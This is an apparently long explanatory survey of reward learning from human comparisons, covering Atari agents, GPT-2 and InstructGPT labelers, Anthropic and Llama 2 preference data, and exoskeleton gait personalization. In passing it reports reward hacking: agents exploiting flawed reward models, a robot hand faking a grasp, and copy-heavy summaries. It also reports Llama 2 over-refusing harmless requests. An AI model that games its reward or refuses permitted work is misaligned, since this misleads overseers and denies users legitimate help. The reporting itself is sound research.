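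In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) tried to separate mistakes from differences in goals. They estimated the contractors' error rate at 5 to 10 percent. When they added random errors at that rate to the oracle's answers, performance fell only a little in most games but a lot in Montezuma's Revenge.

Agents also did worse when the labelers' goals differed from the game's scoring. In Pong and Breakout, labelers valued hitting the ball over scoring points, so the learned reward sometimes favored dropping the ball to get an easy hit after the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, labelers penalized dying, which the game's score does not, and the agent became passive. More labels would not have helped in these cases, because they would have taught the agent the same goal more precisely.

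The contractors may not have been at fault. The 2017 instructions for Breakout list hitting the ball ahead of breaking the blocks. If the contractors in 2018 had similar instructions, they may have just followed them.

### Choosing clips by disagreement

Both laboratories wanted to ask people few questions. Christiano and colleagues sought behavior that people prefer "while making as few queries as possible to the human". In DeepMind's announcement, *Learning through human feedback*, Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) wrote that the number of comparisons, several hundred to several thousand, would "need to be reduced" for real-world use. OpenAI promised to keep working on reducing it.

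They also used a form of active query selection. A full probability distribution over a neural network's parameters was impractical, so they trained three reward models, each on a different random resampling of the answers. For every question they planned to ask, the software drew about ten candidate pairs of clips. It used all three models to predict the answers and kept the pairs on which the predictions varied most.

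Suppose the three models give the left clip a 90, a 50 and a 10 percent chance of winning. They can't all be right, so the labeler's answer should be informative. If all three give it 50 percent, the variance is zero and the software skips the pair. Two identical clips would always have zero variance, so the method avoids the flaw that volume removal had in the driving work. But three networks are a very small sample of the reward functions that would fit the labelers' answers, and where the networks share a mistake, their predictions don't differ.

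The researchers tested the method with *ablations*, removing one component at a time and rerunning the experiment. In some tasks the agent did better when the software picked clips at random. The researchers call their selection rule "a crude approximation" and say they would ideally have used the expected value of the information in each answer. Ibarz and colleagues found that the rule did no better than random choice and slowed updates to the reward model, so they dropped it.

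Later results were more favorable. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) compared selection rules on a simulated four-legged robot, with programs in place of human teachers, and choosing by disagreement beat choosing at random. The agent had first practiced varied movements without any reward, which may have given the software more diverse clips to choose from. The methods in the benchmark often performed poorly when the simulated teacher could give wrong answers, so it is unclear how much of the gain would remain with contractors.

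Zhou and Biyik (2026) report in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* that disagreement remains the most common rule for neural reward models, while information gain is the state of the art for small ones. They try to bring information gain to neural networks by tracking uncertainty in only a few directions of the parameter space. This lets the method sample as many plausible reward models as it needs without training each one separately. In simulated robotics benchmarks, it needed as few comparisons as the four alternatives they tested, or fewer, and ran much faster.

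In the 2017 ablations, the timing of the questions had a clearer effect than how they were selected. When all the comparisons came from the beginning of training, the reward model was trained only on clumsy play. Some Pong agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so they kept up the same rally indefinitely. Ibarz and colleagues saw something similar when they froze a finished reward model and trained a new agent on it. In three games the agent exploited flaws in the reward model, so its predicted reward rose while its actual score fell.

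A passenger whose driving preferences are modeled with four weights can answer all her questions in one sitting, and planning software can then use the result. Here, people had to be available for as long as the agent kept finding new things to do, which is easier to arrange with paid contractors.

Ibarz and colleagues had more success saving human time by letting the agent start from recordings of an expert player, which typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance.

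### Five hours of labor, one day of computing

The number of comparisons is a poor measure of how much work people do. In earlier work on learning policies, Akrour and colleagues had asked people to compare whole trajectories. Christiano and colleagues gathered about 100 times as many comparisons using less than 10 times as much human time, so each comparison must have been at least 10 times faster on average.

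The researchers chose the clip length by trial. Longer clips gave the reward model more information per clip but less per frame. With very short clips, people spent most of their time working out what was happening. Beyond a certain length, the time they needed grew in proportion to the length of the clip, and the researchers tried to use the shortest clips for which this was true.

A footnote estimates the cost of one Atari experiment. About 5,000 labels take five hours of labor, which costs $36 at the US minimum wage, and a day on a machine with one graphics processor costs $25. Because computing costs about as much as the labor, the paper concludes that "we are already hitting diminishing returns" on reducing the number of labels.

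The arithmetic partly supports their claim. Halving the labels would save $18 of the $61 total, and a method that needed no labels would still cost $25. But the budget covers only the time contractors spend answering, not the cost of finding and checking them. It also would not apply to a passenger, because hiring someone else can't make up for that person's limited patience. Their claim is also slightly at odds with DeepMind's remark that the number of comparisons had to come down. The two statements are compatible if most real tasks take longer to judge than a two-second clip of Pong.

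### Buying labels for text

Two years later, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to GPT-2, an OpenAI language model with 774 million parameters. In two of the four tasks, the model had to continue a passage from a book, in a positive and happy style in one and a vividly descriptive style in the other. In the remaining two, it had to summarize news articles and Reddit posts.

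OpenAI bought the labels from Scale AI, which distributes such work to freelancers. Labelers picked the best of four texts instead of the better of two because reading the original passage takes time, and a choice among four can provide more information per reading, up to two bits. The Bradley-Terry model extends to four options by making the chance of choosing one equal to its exp(r) divided by the sum of exp(r) over all four.

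For style, 5,000 of these choices were enough. Labelers preferred the trained model's continuations to the original model's 88 percent of the time for positive sentiment and 86 percent for descriptiveness. Quadrupling the data to 20,000 choices made almost no difference, with labelers preferring the resulting model to the 5,000-choice one 52 percent of the time on sentiment and 53 percent on descriptiveness. Ziegler and colleagues call the two similar and note that differences between training runs could easily be larger than this.

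GPT-2's earlier training probably explains why so few labels sufficed. Networks that have learned to predict text can also learn to classify its sentiment from very few examples. Ziegler and colleagues built the reward model by attaching a weighted sum, with random initial weights, to the features that GPT-2 had already learned. At the start, then, it had the same form as a driving reward, with a neural network in place of the engineer's list. (Training adjusted the network as well as the weights.)

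The number of choices needed also depends on the standard, since sounding happier to a person is a looser requirement than matching a particular function's scores. In a test with a simulated labeler, whose reward function the researchers knew, a model needed 20,000 to 60,000 choices to do nearly as well as one trained directly on that function.

### Who agreed with whom

Scale gave 5 percent of the questions to five different labelers. For two of the tasks, the authors also answered 100 of these questions themselves. Two people choosing at random among four options would agree 25 percent of the time.

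| Who answered | Positive sentiment | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Two labelers | 38% | 46% |
| An author and a labeler | 44% | 38% |
| Two authors | 62% | 61% |

(The main text of the paper gives 38 and 46 percent as the agreement between authors and labelers, but the table in its appendix assigns those figures to pairs of labelers. The table is probably right, since it lists every kind of pair with a margin of error.)

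Even the authors, who designed the tasks and tried to be consistent, disagreed on almost four in ten questions. Many questions offered four similar texts from the same model, and a labeler might have to choose between a summary with a mistake and one that left out the main point.

The middle row of the table may help explain why the labelers agreed less. For the summaries, labelers agreed with each other more than with the authors, as one would expect if they shared a standard that was not the authors'. If they had wanted the same thing as the authors and merely been less careful, an author and a labeler would have agreed more often than two labelers, because only one of the pair would be careless. This is what happened for sentiment. The evidence is only suggestive, because the margins of error are wide, about five points for the pairs that include an author.

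Scale's quality control could not have caught such a standard if the trusted labelers behind its test questions shared it. Scale first taught the task to this small group, using the written instructions and about 100 examples from the authors. When several of them agreed on a question, Scale used it as a test question and mixed it in with the real ones. Freelancers who did badly on the test questions lost the work, so their answers stopped entering the pool. Using only questions with a clear answer made this a fairer test of care, but it still couldn't distinguish a careless freelancer from a careful one with different taste.

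### The smart copiers

OpenAI used 60,000 labels for the summaries. The labelers themselves preferred the model's summaries to ones written by people 96 percent of the time for Reddit posts and 84 percent of the time for news articles.

The model had mostly learned to copy. On Reddit posts, 71 percent of its sentences came straight from the original, and on news articles 98 percent did. Ziegler and colleagues call such models "smart copiers" because the models choose what to copy. The model began its summary with the first three words of the Reddit post 28 percent of the time, but almost never if the post opened with a greeting like "hi" or "hello". The labels may not have caused this, since GPT-2 already skipped greetings before it was trained on any labels.

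The main advantage of copying is accuracy. The authors checked 30 summaries from each dataset and found that 26 of the copying model's Reddit summaries and 29 of its news summaries were accurate. For a model trained to imitate human-written summaries, the counts were 8 and 19, because it paraphrased and often got things wrong. The instructions told labelers to mark down information that was not in the original, and they did not mention copying. On this reading, the labelers followed their instructions, and copying was the safest way for the model to get good ratings.

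But accuracy can't explain why labelers preferred copied sentences to the human-written summaries. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) reports that the researchers found those summaries accurate and better at conveying the overall message. Labelers also chose the output of a program that copies the first three sentences of the original over the trained model's summaries, 55 percent of the time on Reddit posts and 60 percent on news. OpenAI suggests that labelers who wanted to work fast could check whether a summary copied the original, and pick it if it did, without judging its quality. Nobody tested this directly, but it fits the results, including the pattern of agreement for the Reddit summaries.

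If so, the reward model learned to predict the labelers' choices, which is what maximum likelihood trains it to do. The mistake was assuming that those choices measured the quality of a summary. Pooling labelers does not correct this, because averaging does not remove a bias they all share.

The comparisons between models trained on different amounts of data are consistent with this, though noisy. On Reddit posts, the model with 60,000 labels beat the one with 15,000 labels 79 percent of the time but beat the one with 30,000 only 40 percent of the time. On news, it beat the 15,000-label model 47 percent of the time and the 30,000-label model 62 percent of the time. The judges also came from the same workforce that had supplied the training labels, which Ziegler and colleagues call a "perilous" way to evaluate a model. A higher score could simply mean that a model fit the shortcut better.

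OpenAI had encountered a simpler version of the problem in 2017. A simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hold its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp it. The researchers solved this by drawing thick lines in the scene to help people judge depth. For summaries, Ziegler and colleagues suggest instead asking labelers to describe what is wrong with a summary or suggest a correction. Labelers who disagree about which fault is worst may still agree that each fault is real.

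### Labels on a deadline

The way OpenAI collected the labels caused part of the trouble. As in the Atari work, the researchers wanted comparisons of the model's current output, because a reward model fitted to old output may misjudge new kinds of text. So they gathered labels throughout training and refitted the reward model 19 times. Scale typically had to return answers within about 30 minutes.

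For style, this *online* collection was no better than labeling only the original model's output. For summaries it seemed to help, since labelers preferred the model trained this way about 65 percent of the time on both datasets. But a bug in any part of the system stopped everything, and the short deadline made it hard to check the labelers. By the time Scale identified a poor labeler, some of their answers had often already been used to train the reward model. Ziegler and colleagues blame the quality of the data, more than its quantity, for their disappointing summaries.

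They planned to work in large batches from then on, alternating between collecting labels and training. They pointed out that this would suit active learning, since the reward model is an ordinary supervised model and existing methods for choosing batches of questions would apply to it. But they did not try any, and their labelers judged texts sampled at random from the model.

The paper also corrects the earlier budget in one respect. Finding reliable labelers means paying for test questions and discarding the answers of people who fail them. For a short training run, this can easily cost more than the labels the researchers use. The cost matters less in a longer run, or when the same labelers go on to other tasks, because further labels from people who have already passed are comparatively cheap. OpenAI nevertheless expected in 2019 that the price of human data would keep its volume low,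 but that prediction began to fail with its next summarization dataset.

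## 2020 to 2026: One reward model from thousands of contractor comparisons

OpenAI returned to summarization in 2020 and supervised its labelers much more closely. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) collected 64,832 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. This was only slightly more than the 60,000 labels behind the "smart copiers" of 2019, but collecting the comparisons took thousands of hours of labor. Even 2,000 hours would average almost two minutes per comparison, whereas contractors had needed three to five seconds to judge a clip of an Atari game.

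The labelers stood in for the researchers. The paper defines the task as producing summaries that are as good as possible "according to our judgments", and says OpenAI hired labelers because the researchers had "limited capacity to do comparisons". Under this definition, a labeler who disagrees with a careful researcher has made a mistake. OpenAI designed much of the new procedure to reduce such disagreements.

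### Teaching labelers the researchers' standard

The researchers first compared many summaries themselves. They then hired a few labelers to do the same, discussed the disagreements, and wrote instructions for everyone else. New recruits came from Upwork, a freelancing platform, and from two labeling companies. They began with paid training on a shared set of examples. For some examples, recruits immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Those who worked fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough could stay.

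For each real comparison, a labeler read the summaries before the post and wrote down what each one seemed to mean. This exposed ambiguities that someone who had already read the post might miss. The labeler then rated, on a nine-point scale, how confident they were that one summary was better. Ziegler and colleagues' labelers may have saved time by picking whatever was copied from the original. That shortcut would have saved less time here, because labelers had to write their interpretations first.

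Between 10 and 20 percent of each labeler's questions came from a shared pool, so the researchers could measure agreement. They also answered some questions themselves, held office hours, discussed difficult cases in a chat room and fired the weakest performers. To check whether labelers' standards were drifting, they repeated one kind of comparison in most batches, between summaries from an early model and summaries written by people. The rate at which labelers preferred one over the other stayed fairly constant.

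All this took longer than the 30-minute deadlines of 2019 had allowed. Stiennon and colleagues sent labelers large batches of comparisons, retrained their models on everything collected so far, and then sent more. They had no systematic plan for which models' summaries to include and "chose what seemed best at the time".

Labelers preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with the reward model to human-written ones 61 percent of the time. For a model ten times as large, trained only to imitate human-written summaries, the figure was 43 percent. Training with the reward model also made summaries longer, which accounted for some of the improvement. After a correction for length, labelers still preferred the summaries of a 6.7-billion-parameter model to the human-written ones about 65 percent of the time.

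### One label or three?

Labelers agreed with each other on 72 percent of the training comparisons and with the researchers on about 73 percent. Random answers would agree half the time. The paper's main text gives 77 percent for labelers and researchers, but only for summaries from a single model, on which two researchers agreed with each other 73 percent of the time. When the researchers talked a comparison over, their agreement rose to about 95 percent. Many of their disagreements therefore probably came from details one of them had overlooked, though people may also give way to each other in a discussion.

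For some comparisons, Stiennon and colleagues had enough answers to take the majority of three labelers, which raised agreement with the researchers from 72 to 77 percent. A simple calculation shows why the gain was not larger. Suppose that every comparison has a right answer and that everyone, researchers included, independently finds it 83 percent of the time. Two people then agree on 72 percent of comparisons, because they are both right on 69 percent and both wrong on 3 percent. The majority of three labelers is right 92 percent of the time but agrees with a researcher only 78 percent of the time, because the researcher is still wrong on 17 percent of comparisons.

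The predicted 78 percent is close to the measured 77, so the data fit a model in which labelers share a standard and make random mistakes. But the numbers would be the same if nobody made mistakes and tastes split 83 to 17 on every pair. In that case, a majority vote would identify the more popular taste more reliably than a single label would.

Despite the gain from majority voting, the researchers usually collected one label per comparison so they could cover as many comparisons as possible. This makes sense because fitting a reward model already averages over labelers. If one labeler carelessly prefers a summary with an invented detail, but others mark down invented details in summaries of other posts, the fitted model will mostly score such details down, since the same parameters score all the summaries. Spreading three labels over three posts gives a less reliable answer about each post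 than putting all three on one, but it also shows the model more of the ways summaries can differ.

The researchers trained reward models with 160 million to 13 billion parameters on 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons to measure how much more data helped. They defined accuracy as how often a model gave the higher score to the summary that a labeler chose. Doubling the number of comparisons raised accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the model size raised it by about 1.8.

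With a fixed number of labels, collecting three per comparison would leave a third as many comparisons. At the measured rate, this would lower accuracy by about 1.7 points, which cleaner labels would have to make up. Stiennon and colleagues did not report testing this directly, but their attempts to clean the data suggest that it would not have been worthwhile. Low-confidence labels were less useful than confident ones but still better than nothing, and removing the labelers who agreed least with the others did not help.

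Because each doubling of the comparisons adds the same 1.1 points of accuracy, each gain takes twice as many new labels as the one before. Going from 8,000 comparisons to 16,000 takes 8,000 more labels, while going from 64,000 to 128,000 takes 64,000 more. A larger model needs more computing but no extra labels.

The reward model was still more biased toward longer summaries than its labelers were. The researchers asked people to improve summaries with small edits and then checked whether others preferred the edited version. When the edit made a summary shorter, people preferred it 76 percent of the time, but the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model scored it higher only 63 percent of the time. As the researchers optimized the summarizer more strongly for predicted reward, labelers liked its summaries more at first and then less, until higher predicted rewards went with worse summaries.

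### InstructGPT's forty contractors

Ouyang and colleagues extended the procedure from summaries to almost anything OpenAI's customers typed. Customers asked for stories, lists of ideas, answers to questions and rewritten emails, and some of their prompts were offensive or politically sensitive. Labelers therefore needed broader judgment than summaries had required.

Candidates took a screening test in which they flagged sensitive text, ranked answers by quality, and wrote responses to delicate prompts. The researchers compared the flags and rankings with their own and graded the written responses out of seven. The cutoffs were flexible, at about 75 percent agreement and a grade of six. Candidates also named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognize sensitive speech. OpenAI could not legally hire contractors by demographic group, so it used these answers to assemble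 a team that could together recognize many kinds of offensive content.

Someone with excellent judgment but different priorities from the researchers could fail the ranking part of such a test, so the team's members agree partly because they were hired for agreeing. But screening can't fully explain their agreement. OpenAI also hired a second group of labelers who took no screening test and supplied no training data, and they agreed with each other 77 percent of the time, compared with 73 percent for the screened team. The paper does not explain the difference, but the second group may have compared answers that differed more in quality.

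To collect comparisons faster, the researchers asked labelers to rank between four and nine answers to each prompt. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs, but the pairs are not independent, because if A ranks above B and B above C, then A must rank above C. There are 362,880 ways to rank nine answers, so a ranking carries at most about 18.5 bits, roughly half of what 36 independent comparisons could carry.

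The pairs overlapped, so when the researchers shuffled them all together, the reward model trained on the same answer up to eight times in a single pass through the data and began to memorize it. They solved this by processing all the pairs from one prompt at once. The training set had 33,207 prompts, about four-fifths from customers and the rest from labelers. That gives roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million pairs before removing ties.

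OpenAI trained the largest InstructGPT model from GPT-3, and labelers preferred its answers to GPT-3's 85 percent of the time. They even preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion. The reinforcement learning for the largest model took less than 2 percent of the computing used to train GPT-3, so by the labelers' standard it improved the model with very little additional computing.

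### Whose preferences?

A reward model trained on comparisons from a team of 40 might learn the habits of those 40 people. Ouyang and colleagues tested for this in two ways. They asked the second group of labelers to judge the finished models, and these labelers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original team. They also divided the labelers who had supplied training data into five groups, trained reward models on four of them, and predicted the choices of the fifth. The reward models correctly predicted 69.6 percent of the held-out labelers' choices, compared with 72.4 percent for the labelers they were trained on.

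The drop of about three points suggests that most of what the reward model learned carried over to the second group, and that a small part was specific to its own labelers. The model also predicted its own labelers' choices about as well as those labelers predicted each other's. But the second group came from the same companies as the first and did the same paid job. Neither test measured whether the customers who had written the prompts preferred the answers.

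The paper reports a voluntary survey of its labelers, with 19 responses, in which 22 percent were Filipino, 22 percent Bangladeshi and 17 percent American. The researchers also influenced the labels, because they wrote the instructions and answered questions about difficult cases. Customers influenced the data through their prompts, and a customer's interests can differ from those of the people who use its product. For example, a company may want a chatbot that keeps people on its website as long as possible. For most of the project, OpenAI admitted customers from a waitlist that had started with its own employees. This biased the list toward the employees' networks, so the customers were not a typical sample of potential users.

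The instructions could reverse a labeler's answer, as with the two versions of Enduro. OpenAI told InstructGPT's labelers to put helpfulness to the user first when producing training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. The researchers also asked labelers to reward humility about what one knows, and they suspect that this is partly why the model hedged too much. For example, it replied that there is no way to accurately predict what happens if someone fires a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed.

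Ouyang and colleagues conclude that nobody can train a system to match everyone's preferences at once. They suggest models that different groups can adapt to their own values, and giving more weight to labelers from a minority group when a text particularly affects that group. Their dataset was badly suited to finding such cases because, to save money, they had most comparisons labeled by only one contractor each.

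### From 162,000 comparisons to 1.4 million

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes a looser approach at Anthropic, where researchers mostly let labelers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. Labelers held conversations with a language model, saw two possible replies at each turn, and chose the more helpful and honest one. In separate conversations, labelers tried to provoke harmful replies and picked the more harmful of the two.

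A labeler in this setup was a little more like the passenger choosing between two merges, because she judged replies to a request she had written herself. But she was usually paid to make up her requests, and the reward model was still trained on her answers combined with the other labelers'.

The researchers selected labelers for how well they wrote and how varied their conversations were, rather than by agreement, reasoning that people who held interesting conversations would also judge replies well. Early in the project, about 20 people produced 80 percent of the data. Researchers and labelers agreed only about 63 percent of the time, which the paper calls poor.

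Bai and colleagues reasonably objected to using agreement as a measure of quality. Choosing between replies was harder in more sophisticated conversations, so labelers who raised difficult topics often got lower agreement scores. Selecting for agreement could have removed some of the best labelers or encouraged them to ask easy questions. They hoped that a varied dataset and the "wisdom of the crowd" would be about as useful as a smaller dataset with stricter checks.

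The first dataset had 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmfulness. Anthropic trained a reward model on it, generated replies to each message (usually 16), and showed labelers the ones with the highest scores. This produced another 52,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 2,000 for harmfulness. Over about five weeks, the researchers then collected 22,000 more from models they retrained roughly every week, which brought the total to about 162,000.

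As in OpenAI's earlier work, the new comparisons kept the reward model up to date with the chatbot's output. The reward model was less accurate on pairs in which both replies scored highly, and such pairs became more common as the chatbot improved. Bai and colleagues split their data in half and trained a separate reward model on each half, using one to train a chatbot and the other to check it. The two reward models gave similar scores for about the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the one used for training gave higher scores than the one used for checking, a sign that the chatbot was exploiting peculiarities of the reward model it was trained with.

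Meta repeated the cycle of collecting comparisons and retraining on a much larger scale. *Llama 2* (2023), its paper on the chatbots of that name, reports 1,418,091 comparisons in 14 weekly batches, which grew from 5,561 in the first batch to 249,356 in the last. Meta hired more labelers, and they became faster with practice.

| Project | Comparisons | Who wrote the prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | 64,832 | Reddit users |
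| Ouyang and colleagues | Roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million, from 33,207 ranked sets | Mostly OpenAI customers |
| Bai and colleagues | About 162,000 | Labelers |
| *Llama 2* | 1,418,091 | Labelers |

(The Meta paper lists OpenAI's summarization data as 176,625 comparisons, nearly three times Stiennon and colleagues' own count, so totals from different papers may not be strictly comparable.)

Before this, Meta had paid people to write example answers for the chatbot to imitate, but it stopped after collecting 27,540. Researchers checked 180 examples by hand and found that the chatbot's own answers were often as good as the human-written ones, so they decided labelers' time was better spent on comparisons.

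Meta's labelers also rated how much better their preferred answer was, from "significantly better" to "negligibly better" or unsure. On the helpfulness test set, the helpfulness reward model predicted the labeler's choice 81 percent of the time when the labeler saw a significant difference, but only 55 percent of the time when the difference was negligible. Its overall accuracy was 63 percent. As the chatbot improved, a growing share of comparisons fell into the negligible group because both answers tended to be good. Later comparisons were therefore harder to predict on average, and each one probably improved the reward model less.

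Even so, accuracy was still rising when Meta stopped collecting. The paper takes this as a sign that more labels would raise it further, and argues that a better reward model leads directly to a better chatbot, other things being equal. The second claim is somewhat optimistic, since optimization eventually made Stiennon and colleagues' summaries worse. Meta collected new comparisons and retrained every week partly to guard against that problem.

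### What pooling does well

The best evidence that pooling averages out mistakes comes from Anthropic's labelers, who agreed least with the researchers. On about 320 comparisons, Bai and colleagues found that their largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the labelers did. Anthropic had trained the model on the labelers' choices, so combining many people's answers may have produced better judgments than a typical labeler's, at least by the researchers' standard. Those choices can't fully explain the result, because the model had already gone through a separate round of preference training. The difference and the sample were also small, but the result is what one would expect if labelers' errors partly cancel.

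Mistakes that labelers share do not cancel out. Anthropic told its labelers that lying isn't helpful, but they often preferred replies with web links that did not work. The reward models had a similar weakness. In one test, researchers wrote two responses to a question about how US presidential elections work: an admission of not knowing and a confident answer with the wrong numbers of electors. The reward models scored the confident answer much higher.

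Pooling also covers far more subjects than one person could. At two minutes per comparison, Meta's dataset would take a single person working full time more than 23 years. A user who has never asked a chatbot about a medicine has given it no comparisons about medicines, but she will want a correct answer when she does ask. Other people's comparisons can help because she presumably shares their wish for accurate information. This argument for pooling is stronger for facts than for style, where her preferences are more likely to differ from theirs.

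Finally, a developer may want some standards to hold whatever the user prefers. Someone planning a bank robbery, to take one of Anthropic's examples, would probably prefer the most useful plan, and a reward learned from his choices would favor giving it to him. A developer with a team of labelers can instruct them all to mark such answers down. Meta trained a separate reward model for safety, with its own guidelines, because it was hard to train a single model on both when to help and when to refuse.

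A common standard can also go wrong for everyone at once. *Llama 2* reports that the chatbot refused to explain how to make a "bomb drink" for a party and to give a recipe for "Christmas crack", a kind of candy. On a set of harmless prompts with dangerous-sounding words, mistaken refusals rose from 15 to 27 percent as Meta added safety data. Another prompt contained instructions to play a woman with strong opinions about pizza and an invitation to go out for a slice. The version trained on all the safety data declined, saying it was not appropriate to discuss strong opinions about pizza in a professional setting.

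When users want different things, neither random mistakes nor lack of coverage is a reason to give them all the same reward. Stiennon and colleagues made this point about their own method in 2020. They thought it was fairly easy to say what makes a good summary. For tasks on which people disagree about what the model should do, they thought researchers' labels would probably be the wrong "gold standard", and wrote that developers should hire labelers from the groups the technology affects.

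### What developers disclose

To judge a pooled reward, readers need to know how many comparisons went into it, who made them, what instructions those people had, and how often they agreed. OpenAI and Anthropic published most of this information in 2020 and 2022, so readers can check, for example, whether InstructGPT's reward model also predicts the choices of labelers whose comparisons it was not trained on.

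The record is less clear for Meta's later models, though the company's 2024 paper on Llama 3 does describe preference data. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers document the values and data behind their language models, describes in detail how Meta used its preference data for Llama 2, but overstates the later gap when it says there is "no related information in follow-up work". That remark also concerns only the Llama models, so it is not evidence that other developers disclose nothing.

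A count of human comparisons would describe only part of a current system's training. Other AI models can also judge answers, sometimes using a written list of criteria called a rubric, and users can rate the replies they receive. A rubric reflects the preferences of whoever wrote it, and ratings reflect those of the users who chose to respond. Unless a developer discloses how much weight each source has, outsiders can't tell whose preferences the final reward mostly reflects.

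## 2020 to 2026: Assistive robots, from one wearer to data shared between users

Assistive devices make the strongest case for a personal reward. An exoskeleton is a powered frame that fits over a person's legs and moves them. Bodies differ, so a gait that suits one person may not suit another. A contractor can judge two answers to a stranger's request, but he can't feel whether an exoskeleton is comfortable for the wearer.

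There is also no obvious measurement to replace the wearer's answers. Some researchers tune exoskeletons to reduce the energy a wearer burns. Tucker, Novoseller and colleagues (2019), in *Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization*, measured this energy use in people walking in Atalante, an exoskeleton for people with impaired mobility. The measurements didn't show which gaits people preferred, because Atalante does the walking without effort from the wearer.

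### Finding a comfortable gait

Atalante has 12 motorized joints. Engineers compute its gaits in advance and store them in a library, so the software only has to find the gait each wearer likes best. Tucker, Novoseller and colleagues began with step length, using 15 values between 8 and 18 centimeters. Three able-bodied people tried 20 gaits each. They compared each gait with the previous one, because they had trouble remembering more than two at a time. They could also ask for longer or shorter steps, and the software recorded each such request as a preference for the suggested gait over the current one.

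To choose the next gait, the software drew a reward function at random from its current probability distribution over reward functions and picked the gait that function scored highest. Early draws varied a lot, so the wearer tried many kinds of gait, but later draws mostly favored similar ones. The driving studies chose questions only for what the answers would reveal, which is fine when people watch clips on a screen. A wearer has to walk in every gait the software asks about, so it helps if most of them are pleasant.

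After the 20 trials, each person walked with the gaits that the model rated best, average and worst, and ranked them without knowing which was which. All three people's rankings matched the model's. Random guessing would produce this result one time in 216, although telling the best gait from the worst is fairly easy.

In *Human Preference-Based Learning for High-dimensional Optimization of Exoskeleton Walking Gaits* (2020), Tucker, Cheng and colleagues then searched six parameters: step length, duration, width and height, and two angles of the pelvis. Ten values for each parameter give a million possible gaits, and the earlier method would have had to update its estimate of every one after each answer. The new method draws a line in a random direction through the best gait found so far. It updates its estimates only for the gaits on that line and those the wearer has already tried or suggested.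 With ten gaits on the line, that is at most 68 gaits on the thirtieth trial.

Six able-bodied people who had never used an exoskeleton each completed 30 trials in about an hour. They then compared the gait predicted to be best for them with four random ones, without knowing that this was a test.

| Wearer | Height | Preferred step length | Preferred step duration | Test answers favoring the predicted gait |
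|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.85 m | 8.4 cm | 0.94 s | 3 of 4 |
| 2 | 1.67 m | 13.6 cm | 1.04 s | 4 of 4 |
| 3 | 1.64 m | 13.7 cm | 0.92 s | 4 of 4 |
| 4 | 1.80 m | 12.7 cm | 0.99 s | 1 of 4 |
| 5 | 1.63 m | 16.1 cm | 1.05 s | 4 of 4 |
| 6 | 1.66 m | 17.7 cm | 1.11 s | 4 of 4 |

The wearers preferred the predicted gait in 20 of 24 comparisons, where guessing would give about 12. Their preferred step lengths covered almost the whole available range. The two tallest people ended up with the shortest steps, contrary to what leg length might suggest, but their test answers also fit the predictions least well.

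### Would one gait have been enough?

Some of the spread in the table may be error. A wearer who hardly cares about step length would still get a number in that column. The researchers did not repeat the procedure on any wearer to see whether it led to the same gait, or have wearers try each other's gaits.

They did, however, test whether other people's answers could predict a wearer's own. Katz and colleagues did not report such a test for their drivers. The researchers fitted a formula for stable walking, with four adjustable weights, to the test answers of five wearers and used it to predict the answers of the sixth, repeating this for each wearer. The formula predicted only 12.5 percent of wearer 5's answers, but between 62.5 and 100 percent for each of the others.

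Wearer 5 preferred gaits in which the pressure under the feet closely followed the body's center of mass, while wearer 1 preferred gaits in which the two were far apart, so that the body tips into the next step. A reward fitted to the other five people would have given wearer 5 the wrong kind of gait. This is better evidence for personal rewards than any of the driving studies, although it comes from one person and a few answers.

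*ROIAL* (2020) describes a way to learn how much a wearer likes each gait across the whole range, including mediocre ones, which makes it easier to compare people. Wearers rate each gait as "very bad," "bad," "neutral" or "good," and can also compare it with the previous one. The software tries to avoid gaits it predicts will be "very bad," meaning that the wearer would feel unsafe or never want to repeat them.

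Three non-disabled people each tried 40 of these gaits, chosen from 1,750 combinations of four parameters, with 30 used for training and 10 for testing. All three strongly disliked gaits with the smallest pelvis angles, but they disagreed about step length and duration. The preferences of the two more experienced wearers seemed to depend most on step duration and the sideways tilt of the pelvis, while the newcomer's seemed to depend most on its forward tilt. Experience may change what people want from an exoskeleton, or these three may just have different tastes.

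Most predicted ratings in the *ROIAL* experiment were within one category of the wearer's own. This is a weak test, since a program that always predicted "neutral" would be within one category of every rating except "very bad."

None of the volunteers in the three studies needed an exoskeleton, and Tucker and colleagues expect people with paraplegia to have different preferences. The studies are therefore better evidence that the methods can find a gait someone likes than evidence of which gaits patients would choose.

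Research on individual wearers has continued, for example in *Rapid Online Learning of Hip Exoskeleton Assistance Preferences* (2025) and *Context-Continuous Preference Learning for Exoskeleton Personalization* (2026). *Personalized Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance via Preference-based Bayesian Optimization* (2026) also learns from each wearer during use. The researchers considered training on many people's preferences but decided against it because of the cost of collecting the data.

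### Rewards that can peak in the middle

Wearer 2's preferred step length, 13.6 centimeters, was near the middle of the range. A weighted sum of the gait parameters cannot represent this preference, because it always gives the highest reward to the longest step if the weight on step length is positive and to the shortest if it is negative. An engineer could add a feature for the distance from 13.6 centimeters, but would have to know the wearer's preference already.

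The exoskeleton researchers avoided this problem by modeling the reward as a *Gaussian process*, a probability distribution over functions that assumes similar behaviors have similar rewards. If a and b are the feature values of two behaviors, a common formula for the correlation between their rewards is

exp(−θ × ‖a − b‖²)

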